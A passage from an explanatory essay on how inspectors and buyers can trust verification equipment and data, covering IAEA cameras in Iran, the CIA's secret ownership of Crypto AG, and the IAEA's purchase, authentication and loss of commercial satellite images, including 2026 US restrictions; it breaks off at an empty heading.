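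The examination was a weak form of certification. The terms let the IAEA supply the sample and did not say that Iran could choose it from a batch. With random selection, which MacArthur and colleagues propose for warhead inspections, Iran would have learned more about the four cameras that went on the walls.

The sample also could not settle the original accusation, that the old cameras had been used to spy on the workshop. Iran held those cameras, and opening them jointly would have been a more direct test. By December it had shown the IAEA the cameras and most of their storage media, but the media from one destroyed camera were missing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera*. Grossi said he had "doubts" about this, and the agency had to ask whether Iran had removed part of the record.

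Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* quotes unnamed sources as saying that the new cameras were installed on schedule. By then the IAEA had gone about six months without cameras in a workshop that helped determine how many centrifuges Iran could build. Grossi hoped the new cameras would help "put the story back together", but they could not show what had happened before they were installed. For those months, inspectors would have to rely on Iran's records and what they could infer from the remaining parts.

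The settlement did not last. In June 2022, after the Board of Governors criticised Iran over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. This time the reason was openly political and unrelated to what the cameras contained. From June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and the IAEA lost much of its access, Iranian officials accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel and of preparing the ground for the attack. Grossi denied this. Opening a camera could not resolve these accusations, because they concerned what the agency's staff did with information they already had.

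### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG made cipher machines, not monitoring instruments, but its customers bought them for much the same reason that an inspectorate buys a signing device. Both kinds of buyer need to protect messages with mathematics that they cannot easily check themselves. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, and many were reassured that the company was Swiss.

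The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in February 2020 that US and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG. Their report, which the Daily Herald ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, drew on a 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officials. The two services bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The CIA was the sole owner from June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, and sold off the assets in 2018.

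Both services declined to comment, but US and German officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic. A committee of the Swiss parliament, the GPDel, obtained the CIA history separately and had no doubt that it was genuine. The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) does point out some errors in the CIA history's account of Switzerland.

The company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for most others. In the 1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, realized that an electronic cipher machine could repeat itself while appearing to produce an endless stream of random characters. A simplified example shows why repetition matters. A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on, and the machine adds a secret number to each letter, starting again from A after Z.

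| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | TANK | SHIP |
| Secret numbers | 5, 17, 8, 22 | 5, 17, 8, 22 |
| Text sent | YRVG | XYQL |

Each message looks like nonsense by itself. But if an eavesdropper subtracts the second from the first, letter by letter, the secret numbers cancel out. The result is the difference between TANK and SHIP, so anyone who guesses one word can calculate the other. This would not work if the numbers never repeated.

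From about 1979, the owners required that weaknesses in the machines be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone found them, easy to pass off as mistakes. The second requirement helped in 1982, when Argentina suspected that its machines had compromised its communications during the Falklands War. The company's scientific adviser, who was working for the CIA, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

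### Who noticed, and why it didn't help

Some of the company's own engineers came close to the truth. Two of them, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, tested one model and concluded they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him after the US National Security Agency complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. All three knew the designs well and could take a machine apart, advantages that customers seldom have.

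The GPDel found that in 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and were weakening the machines it exported. The Swiss army's signals office recommended getting hold of a suspect machine abroad, but it took until 1982 to obtain one from a neighbouring state. A year later the office had found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its user documentation, but it could neither prove nor rule out deliberate tampering.

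The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had imprisoned one of the company's salesmen for nine months. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, only two of whom could describe any alleged manipulation. They also tried to find out who owned the company, but could trace it only to a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, but told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company.

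Being based in a neutral country is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is independent. The GPDel points out that Switzerland's neutral image makes its companies attractive as cover for foreign intelligence services. Auditing vendors, which Haddal and colleagues recommend for safeguards equipment, is still worthwhile, but an international inspectorate has fewer powers than the Swiss police had and would be unlikely to uncover an owner that the police could not.

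The GPDel concluded that Switzerland could be sure of secure encryption only if Swiss-owned companies designed and made the equipment in Switzerland, where officials could inspect it and influence the design. An international inspectorate cannot adopt this remedy because it has no domestic industry. Even for Switzerland, domestic manufacture was not a complete remedy, because another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure machines to the federal government. The broadcaster SRF identified that manufacturer as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

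The GPDel also found that the ability to check cipher equipment is inseparable from the ability to break it, and that Swiss specialists had found and repaired weaknesses in several types of machine. The IAEA would have to borrow such specialists from member states, some of which might have an interest in leaving a weakness in place. Specialists from two rival states, working separately, would be harder to influence than a single team.

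### What an inspection could have found

| | Who could have looked | Most useful inspection | Cost of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM's camera network | UNSCOM, using technicians from another country | Open the equipment and compare it with a parts list | Lost credibility, and a stronger case for abolishing UNSCOM |
| Cameras at Karaj | Iran and the IAEA together | Open the old cameras, and listen for radio signals from new ones | About six months without cameras |
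| Crypto AG's machines | Customers with their own codebreakers | Analyse the full design mathematically | At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts |

The antennas in Iraq should have been the easiest to find, because an antenna is a physical object that either belongs in the equipment or does not. But UNSCOM had difficulty because the supplier's own technicians installed and maintained the network. Iraq could hardly have insisted on doing its own inspection. Tucker lists installing remote monitoring equipment among the powers Iraq had to accept after losing the war.

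Iran could have tested Grossi's claim about the IAEA cameras at Karaj without opening them. A hidden transmitter has to send a signal, and Iran controlled the building, so it could have recorded radio emissions around the cameras from the day the IAEA installed them. Detecting no signal would not have been conclusive, since a hidden transmitter can stay inactive, but a long record would have given Iran more than a suspicion to present to the IAEA.

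Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines had no extra parts and sent no extra signals, so searching for either would not have exposed them. The weakness was in the design, and someone who opened a machine would have found circuits working as the designers intended. Monitoring equipment could have the same kind of flaw if its maker could predict the output of the number generator used to create its signing keys.

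How much damage a suspicion does also depends on how much the accuser wants the equipment. Iran had good reason to distrust Crypto AG when it arrested the salesman in 1992, yet it resumed buying the company's machines almost immediately. In 2021 it kept the IAEA's cameras out of Karaj for months on an accusation it gave no evidence for. Iran needed cipher machines, whereas the cameras mainly served other governments. An inspectorate should expect hosts to treat its equipment more harshly than equipment they have chosen for themselves. Chinese officials may treat the American company Nvidia's AI chips the same way, since they have already suspected them of containing hidden functions.

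The inspectorate can make accusations of spying harder to sustain by letting the host examine randomly chosen units before the first installation rather than after a crisis. The IAEA would give up little secrecy by doing this, because its security reviewers already assume that a host can study a copy of any instrument. A camera that became unsafe once Iranian experts had looked inside would have failed the agency's own standard. The agency would still have to keep the signing keys secret, which it could do by loading them only after the host had finished its examination.

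## How the IAEA buys and checks commercial satellite images

An inspectorate needs the host's permission to install a camera in a building, but not to look at a satellite image. The IAEA has no satellites, so every satellite image it uses comes from a government or a company. It relied on governments until 1999, when companies began selling images sharp enough for its work.

### Borrowed images

In Iraq in the 1990s, IAEA inspectors worked alongside UNSCOM and used pictures from American U-2 aircraft to prepare their visits, even to sites they already knew. A former inspector describes the arrangement in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL. Governments passed sensitive information to the IAEA's Director General and the head of its Iraq team, and only the inspectors who needed it got a briefing. The agency had asked for much of this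 information, such as pictures of factories that could have supported a weapons programme. Over time, the agency's own analysts identified more of these sites.

Borrowed images caused far more trouble in North Korea. In 1992 the country gave inspectors some plutonium and said it had separated all of it from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. The IAEA could check the date because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes any americium already formed. By 1992, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 separated in 1991 would have decayed, compared with 9 per cent for 1990 and 14 per cent for 1989. *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, by Jasani, Richter and colleagues, reports that the agency found three different amounts of americium, which suggested three campaigns and possibly some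 undeclared plutonium.

The IAEA suspected that waste from the extra campaigns was at two sites in Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. Inspectors had already seen one floor of a military building there, but not the floor below ground. In February 1993 the agency showed its Board of Governors US satellite images in which North Korea appeared to be hiding a waste store, and the Board called on the country to let inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It accused IAEA officials of acting on intelligence "fabricated by the United States".

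North Korea would have had a point even if the images were genuine, because a government that supplies images chooses the place and the dates. It can leave out a picture that would support an innocent explanation, and it is unlikely to volunteer pictures of an ally's secret plant. It may also refuse to hand over the originals, because they would reveal how good its satellites are. Jasani and colleagues note that the IAEA could not have analysed the information about Iraq and North Korea in detail because of where it came from.

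The agency still accepts information from governments. Under its Statute, members should provide any information they think would be helpful, and some of its investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with such information. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, material from outside states and organizations is a very small part of what it uses, and analysts validate it and compare it with other evidence. These checks can expose a false image, but the agency may still lack images that a government has withheld. Hans Blix, then the Director General, told NPT members in 1995 that the agency would do better to get images from several sources, or from an international satellite agency.

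### The arrival of sharp commercial images

Civilian satellites had been photographing the Earth since 1972, but their images were too coarse for most safeguards purposes. An image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table applies this to a building 20 metres square. Its last column draws on *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (2021), by Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, all IAEA staff.

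| Satellite | Launched | Resolution | Pixels covering the building | What analysts can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-4 | 1982 | 30 m | Less than 1 | Large industrial areas, roads, rivers |
| SPOT-1 | 1986 | 10 m | 4 | Construction of a large nuclear complex |
| Ikonos | 1999 | About 1 m | 400 | The layout and condition of most nuclear plants |
| WorldView-3 | 2014 | About 0.3 m | 4,400 | Numbers of casks, or whether a vehicle is a car or a container lorry |

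In 1994, Jasani and colleagues began studying how the IAEA could use commercial satellite images, with money from the British and German governments. They examined ordinary and radar images of known nuclear sites, including Tuwaitha in Iraq, Dimona in Israel and Sellafield in England. They thought the agency could have used French SPOT images and some Russian ones to support its request for access in North Korea. These images would have helped answer the charge of fabrication, though at SPOT's resolution an analyst might have seen signs of digging without being able to tell what was there. The researchers warned that satellite images were not enough without information from other sources.

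Once Ikonos was in orbit, the IAEA had to decide whether to employ its own image analysts. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a Swedish blueprint, Andersson (2000) recommended a small unit and estimated that it would cost $0.9 million a year with three experts, $1.5 million with four, or $1.7 million with five. The four-person unit would produce three dossiers a week and handle several hundred images a year. Andersson also advised making suppliers responsible for finding the best available images of a site, so that they would bear the risk of a poor image.

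The unit started work in 2002 and has grown beyond what the blueprint planned. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) gives yearly totals that rise from 556 images in 2017 to 1,951 in 2019, then fall to 1,264 in the pandemic year of 2020. The IAEA acquired 1,768 images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, about five times the 2017 total.

The current cost of this work is harder to determine because the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* refers only to "selected suppliers" and gives no budget or staff total for the unit. In 2018, the American company BlackSky was offering images with one-metre resolution for $400 or less. At $400 each, 2,800 images would cost about $1.1 million. Other companies charged more at the time, and this figure excludes the cost of analysts.

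### How an order works

Suppose a state has declared twelve buildings at a fuel plant, and an IAEA analyst reads a technical article that mentions a new workshop there. Checking this with satellite images would involve several steps:

1. **Choosing the site and the type of image.** The image analyst and the agency's specialists on that state decide what they need to know. An ordinary photograph can show a new roof. If the question is whether anyone is tunnelling, they might prefer radar, which can detect the ground sinking by a few centimetres.
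2. **Searching the archives.** Suppliers keep catalogues of old images, and the agency wants software that searches many of them at once. An archive picture from before construction gives the analyst a baseline, and is the only way to look back in time.
3. **Ordering a new picture.** Most satellites photograph a place only when a customer asks, which the industry calls tasking. The agency buys under contracts signed in advance with its suppliers, and also subscribes to online image services.
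4. **Correcting the image.** Satellites photograph at different angles and in different light. IAEA staff remove these distortions and align the pictures, so that the same pixel covers the same ground in each. They also store each image's metadata, such as when and how the satellite took it, in the agency's own database.
5. **Comparing it with the declaration.** Many states have signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The analyst checks the site plan supplied under it against the picture. If there are thirteen roofs, the agency asks the state about the extra one.
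6. **Keeping the result.** The image stays on file for the next comparison, and inspectors can use it to plan a visit.

Ordering a commercial satellite image does not guarantee receiving one. In *Detection via Persistence*, Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues describe a two-week trial in May 2018 at an industrial plant under construction. BlackSky, which had only a prototype satellite in orbit, placed 33 orders with seven other companies and received 26 images, or 79 per cent. Delivery took just under two days on average, which is fast enough to follow a construction project but too slow to show a lorry while it is still at the gate.

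Step 5 takes the most labour, and the agency is trying to automate part of it. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (Larson and Laffite, 2022) describes a system for detecting changes in buildings. Most earlier software of this kind concentrated on cities, whereas nuclear sites have buildings of many sizes and types. Lafitte and colleagues expect analysts to concentrate on places that software has flagged instead of examining every pixel. They acknowledge a drawback, because analysts have often found something important while looking around the edges of the place they meant to study.

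### What the seller learns and the satellite misses

A supplier can see from an order where the IAEA is looking. If the agency suddenly orders five pictures of a remote valley, someone at the company may guess why, and so may the company's government. UNSCOM had the same problem with its U-2 flights. The agency could hide a real order among false ones, but four decoys for every real order would multiply the bill by five. A subscription covering a whole region would reveal less, if the supplier did not record which parts the analysts opened. In its 2022–2023 plan, the agency also asked donors for credit to process images in Microsoft's cloud, which would involve another company.

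Images also do not show what happens between satellite passes. Until about 2010, the leading commercial satellites photographed a given place roughly once a week, in mid-morning or mid-afternoon to get good light. Suppose moving casks out of a store leaves lorries in view for six hours. One picture a week, taken at a time unrelated to the move, has about a 4 per cent chance of showing them, and one picture a day has a 25 per cent chance. A host that knows when the satellite passes can reduce the chance further by starting the move after it has gone.

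The company Planet has more than 180 satellites and photographs some places several times a day. During the pandemic, the IAEA used Planet's images to follow activity at sites that were hard to visit. These images are coarser than the best available, so analysts interpret them with the help of sharper images of the same place. Clouds can also block the view. Radar works at night and through cloud, but reading radar images takes special training. Because each type of image has limits, a supplier with one excellent satellite cannot replace a mix of suppliers.

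Buying from several suppliers does not make the IAEA independent if they all answer to the same government. Haddal and colleagues say that the US government has traditionally relied on one or two large companies for its sharpest commercial images, and that demand often exceeds what those companies can deliver. The IAEA is a small customer compared with the US government. A government can also forbid its companies to sell certain images.

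Money is another reason buying images has not ended the agency's dependence on states. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the ability to use new kinds of satellite sensor among 17 top priorities that need outside support. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) reports that the agency acquired 157 commercial images of Japan in the weeks after the Fukushima accident, 130 of them donated through a crisis service. Few people would object to such donations in an emergency, but in a dispute over a suspected weapons site, a donor that chose which images to pay for would have some of the influence that the United States had in 1993.

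### Checking that an image is genuine

*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (Crosby and Brenning, 2022) traces a satellite image from the camera through the satellite's computer, the radio link, the ground station and the processing software to the customer. Different organizations may run each stage, and each organization trusts the data it receives from the stage before. Someone could alter the image at any stage.

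Crosby and Brenning of Sandia write that a buyer needs to confirm an image's content, location, orientation, origin, view and time. The IAEA's 2022–2023 plan makes the "integrity and authenticity" of images an explicit aim, but the steps it lists are ways to get more images from more satellites. More images help with authentication because they allow comparisons, but they don't show that any particular file is unaltered.

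Buying directly from the satellite's operator shortens the image's route to the IAEA. A reseller may be cheaper and more convenient, as in the BlackSky trial, but if one platform delivers seven companies' images, all of them depend on that platform. After delivery, the analyst can check whether the metadata agree with the satellite's known orbit. If the file gives a time when the satellite was on the other side of the world, something is wrong. A match is only weak evidence that the image is authentic, because metadata are easy to edit.

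Shadows are harder to fake by accident. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

*h* / tan(*e*)

on level ground, where *e* is the sun's angle above the horizon. A chimney 30 metres tall casts a shadow of about 36 metres when the sun is at 40 degrees and about 17 metres when it is at 60 degrees. At half-metre resolution the difference is nearly 40 pixels, so an analyst should notice if someone has passed off a midsummer picture as an autumn one. The shadows should also point the same way, and a building's walls should lean consistently with the satellite's viewing angle. A careful forger can calculate all of this too. Someone who removes a small shed from a genuine picture has only one shadow to remove.

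The best test for forgery available now is to compare the picture with one that a second company took the same day. A forger would have to alter both, even though they were taken from different angles and perhaps an hour apart. The test is strongest if the companies are in different countries and use different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar. Even then, it won't expose a wooden decoy that the host has put on the ground, because both genuine pictures will show it.

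Crosby and Brenning propose having the satellite sign each image before anyone on the ground can handle it. A sealed unit beside the camera would have its own clock, location sensor and private key. Customers could test the satellite after launch in two ways. They could emit a unique signal from the ground, then look for it in a signed image and compare it with their own log. They could also radio a one-time message to the satellite and require a signed, timed reply within a set period, to confirm that the key is in orbit.

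Sandia had tested a prototype in a laboratory, not in space. Under the scheme, companies would also have to change how they deliver their images, because correcting the colours or straightening the picture would invalidate an ordinary signature. The IAEA could handle this more easily than most customers, because it could take the signed original and correct it itself. As with the pond camera, the IAEA would still have to trust that the signing unit's maker had not kept a copy of the key.

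### Images made by AI

Image generators have made convincing forgeries easier to produce. Parada and colleagues, who work at Oak Ridge, another US national laboratory, warn that a state could forge satellite images to incriminate another state or to conceal its own activity. The IAEA has acknowledged that AI could put false information into the open sources it collects. But there is little evidence of satellite forgeries aimed at the agency. The only manipulation Parada and colleagues describe is an old one, done without AI, in which a Swedish state agency edited aerial photographs to hide a government headquarters under trees and fields.

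A forger would find it easiest to publish a fake satellite image online or give it to a friendly government to pass on to the IAEA. The IAEA can check either by ordering its own image of the site. This works less well if the fake supposedly shows something that has since disappeared, because the agency then depends on whether the archives contain an image from the right time.

Parada and colleagues suggest training AI to look for signs of manipulation, to supplement the human expert's assessment, but they don't report testing such a detector. If forgeries are rare, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one of 2,800 images in a year is forged, and a detector catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine images. It would flag about 28 genuine images, so any given alarm would have only about a 1 in 30 chance of being right. The agency could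 afford to buy a second image after each alarm, but it could not accuse anyone based on an alarm alone.

Honest suppliers also alter images. Maxar, an American satellite company, sells a version of its images that software has sharpened from 30-centimetre resolution to 15. Researchers are developing similar methods that use deep learning to fill in detail based on patterns learned from other images. The result may look better but still show the wrong number of casks in a yard. For evidence, analysts should work from the unsharpened image and keep it on file.

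### When an image is evidence of a breach

An authentic image still needs interpreting. Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, in *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification*, list ambiguity among the limits of using satellite images to look for nuclear tests, because the same activity may have several explanations. The same is true of nuclear plants:

| What the image shows | What the IAEA could reasonably do | What it still would not know |
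|---|---|---|
| A building missing from the declared site plan | Ask for a correction, or for access | What is inside |
| Vapour rising from a reactor's cooling tower | Conclude that the reactor is probably running | How much plutonium it has made |
| Fresh earth over a suspected waste store | Ask for access quickly | Whether this is concealment or ordinary building work |
| Fewer casks in a storage yard | Ask the operator where they went | Whether they contained fuel |

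How close an image comes to proving a breach depends on what the state promised. If the state agreed to list every building on a site, a clear image of an unlisted one is nearly proof of a breach, though perhaps a trivial one. But an image of a roof cannot show that the state broke a promise to declare all its nuclear material.

The images of Yongbyon justified asking for access, but the case against North Korea never depended on them alone. The americium in samples that North Korea itself had supplied had already given the IAEA a reason to doubt the declaration. The images suggested where the missing evidence might be. North Korea then refused to let inspectors look, and Blix told the Board that North Korea was failing in its duty to cooperate. On 1 April 1993, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The refusal was enough for that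 finding, so the Board did not have to decide what was under the ground.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a reactor, built in secret with North Korean help. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and built something else there. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said that the building had been a non-nuclear military site and that the uranium had come from Israeli missiles, and it refused further visits.

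The agency took another three years to reach a conclusion. Satellite images helped it compare the building's size and layout with those of known reactors, and showed that the site had enough pumping capacity to cool one. It combined this evidence with the uranium particles, information from governments and records of Syria's purchases. In May 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

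The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. A physical inspection could have supported stronger wording. An inspector inside the building in August 2007 could have said whether it held a reactor without having to infer it from the shape of the walls.

The IAEA has used satellite images to monitor North Korea for much longer, as it has had no inspectors there since 2009. Analysts watch Yongbyon for changes and keep an inspection plan up to date in case the country lets inspectors return. They can follow construction and tell when a reactor seems to be operating, but they cannot determine how much plutonium there is, as the agency was trying to do in 1992.

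## How a government can withhold images from its companies' satellites

The best check on a doubtful satellite image is a second image from another company, but a government can stop its companies from selling one. The United States did this in 2026, during a war with Iran, mostly by asking companies to withhold images. At the time, the IAEA had no inspectors at the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed a year earlier, and was monitoring them through satellite images.

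### Licences, limits and large contracts

Since 1992, an American company has needed a government licence to photograph the Earth from space. The Secretary of Commerce grants it after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and State (Onoda and Rama 2007, *Satellite Data Dissemination Policy and International Security*). Under the licence, the government can order the company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the American journalism review CJR, such an order is hard to challenge as censorship because it goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper.

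The US government has never formally used this power. A 2020 rule change narrowed it by requiring that any restriction apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Other countries have similar laws. Canada's, passed in 2005, lets the government interrupt a company's service or demand priority for its own orders.

A government can also limit how sharp the images are. In the 1990s a Saudi company sought the rights to an American firm's images of the Middle East, and Israel objected. Congress then barred American companies from releasing images of Israel with a resolution finer than two metres. Under this former limit, a building 20 metres square covered 100 pixels, compared with about 4,400 in the sharpest commercial images today. An analyst could have made out the building but not counted the casks beside it. The limit applied only to American companies, and by 2007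 an Israeli commercial satellite was taking images at a resolution of 0.7 metres.

A government can also buy all the images itself. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The purchase required no order or new law. It would be much harder now, because the American company Planet alone has more than 200 satellites.

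A government that pays for someone else's images can stop sharing them. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought. The IAEA takes the same risk whenever a donor pays for its images.

The least visible method is an informal request to a company that depends on government contracts. A *New York Times* investigation, summarized in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), found that US defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59 per cent of some operators' revenue. Officials give the companies "guidance" about sensitive areas. A company can refuse, but the government is its largest customer. Because there is no formal order, nobody can check the restriction against the 2020 rule on area and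 duration.

### What Planet and Vantor withheld

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, news organizations used satellite images to report damage at US bases. They also used them to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, and concluded that an American missile was probably responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Planet, which supplied many of these images, then restricted them in stages:

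| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours |
| 10 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, including those already taken since 9 March |
| Early July | Restored public access to images taken since 9 March |

*US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) quotes a statement in which Planet presented the 14-day delay as its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. In April it gave a different reason, telling customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet expected the hold to last until the conflict ended. Until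 then, it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. It had its own controls over parts of the Middle East, which could limit who ordered new images and who bought old ones, but it said these "were not put in place in response to a specific U.S. government request" (Gohd, 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*). This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Perhaps officials didn't ask Vantor because its controls already did what they wanted.

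The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the images to attack US and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold would do more. He guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. The case for a longer hold is stronger for fixed targets than Lair allows, because an enemy can still use a month-old picture of a radar station to check whether its missile hit. But Iran had satellite images of its own, and several news organizations reported that it was getting others from China. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. The hold therefore probably hindered outside observers more than it did Iran.

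The hold also probably would not have met the 2020 standard if the government had made it a formal order, because it covered a whole region and had no end date.

### Whether the restrictions still stand

At least some withheld images are later released. *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Planet released about 250,000 images in July, and the BBC used them to examine damage around Isfahan and Bushehr. In October, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the image reseller Apollo Mapping, said that the zones where the company could not deliver images had "shrunk significantly", which implies that some remained.

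More recent reports describe the restrictions as ongoing. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a November *New York Times* video reporting that the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reported that companies were limiting access at the government's request. Neither report maps the affected areas or explains how the restrictions fit with the July release. This is a guess, but Planet may have released the old images while still delaying new ones.

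The restrictions may also become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite companies that hold government contracts. Regulation could improve matters for an inspectorate if it replaced private requests with published rules that exempted treaty verification. It could equally give officials more control over what the companies sell.

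### Watching Iran without inspectors

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Inspectors have not been able to verify that material since. In early June 2026, while Planet's hold was in force, a diplomatic source said that the agency, judging from satellite images, had seen "no more movement" at Natanz, Isfahan and other important sites since the war began, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The IAEA inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr that week.

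News reports on the restrictions do not say whether the IAEA lost access to any images or was exempt. It evidently had some images in June, but they could have come from Planet under the case-by-case rule, a European company, or a member state. Abdel-Ghani warns that the restrictions could harm monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme, among other things, but this does not show that the agency went without images.

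The agency could truthfully report seeing no movement, but that report would be weaker evidence if it had fewer pictures. If Iran moved material for six hours a day, at varying times, over two weeks, analysts with one picture a day would have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one move. With one picture a week, the chance would be 44 per cent.

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month. If the hold applied to the IAEA, the agency would have waited nearly four months for an image taken on 9 March. The image would still have helped the agency work out what had happened, but it would have arrived too late to raise the alarm.

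More images would not have solved every problem. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels. Satellite images can show whether someone has cleared a tunnel entrance, and CNN used them to count 50 reopened entrances out of 69 at Iranian missile sites, but they cannot show what is inside the tunnels.

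### Genuine images and missing ones

Authentication can expose a false image but cannot replace a missing one. During the war, *Washington Post* reporters checked satellite images that Iran had published of more than a hundred strikes on infrastructure used by the United States and its partners. They compared them with older Planet images and free European ones, and Iran's images appeared to be genuine. In a separate search of the Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not cover.

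Numbering the images would help a little. Inspectors in Vienna can detect a missing reading from the neutron counter because its readings are numbered. If a satellite signed and numbered its images, a customer who received the whole series could likewise detect that a picture was missing, but would not know what it showed. Most customers order single pictures, so they could not detect a gap in the series.

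A refusal can also be hard to recognize. Planet announced its hold, so customers knew that it was withholding images. But when BlackSky placed 33 orders in its 2018 trial, seven failed even though there was no war to explain the failures. If a supplier quietly turned down one IAEA order in five, the agency might blame clouds or busy satellites. It would have to track unfilled orders by location and compare them across suppliers to notice that the refusals clustered around one country.

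### Buying from other countries

Journalists who lost Planet's images turned to suppliers in Europe, Asia and South America. Airbus, in France, sells high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each. South Korea's SI Imaging Services also sells high-resolution images. An inspectorate that already has contracts with such companies could switch quickly, and their sharpest images are good enough for most nuclear sites. It might get images less often, though, since CJR describes Planet's daily coverage as unmatched among commercial satellites.

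These suppliers also answer to governments. An Airbus spokesperson would not discuss the company's policy on images of the region, saying only that it complied with sanctions, export controls and international rules. Chinese companies are the least likely to follow an American request. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily provide images of the same areas. But in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran, and an inspectorate that bought from such a firm would face objections from Washington. China could also withhold images of its allies' territory.

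Buyers can guard against withheld images by using several companies whose governments are unlikely to want the same things hidden. An American and a Chinese supplier, for example, would rarely both refuse to photograph the same site.

The European Union's Copernicus programme provides free images from its Sentinel satellites. Sentinel-2 takes ordinary pictures with a resolution of 10 metres, no sharper than those of the first SPOT satellite in 1986, and Sentinel-1 carries radar. During the war, journalists used Sentinel data to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main oil terminal and to map the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. The IAEA could use these images to spot large excavations or a demolished building and to decide where to order sharper images, but it could not use them to see a few casks leaving a yard.

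American influence has extended even to free European images. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that the EU's 27 foreign ministers agreed on 13 July to delay Sentinel images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours, after a request from the United States. A day's delay would do an inspectorate little harm, and the EU published its decision, but the case shows that buying images from a US ally only partly protects the buyer from American influence.

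### Contracts and exemptions

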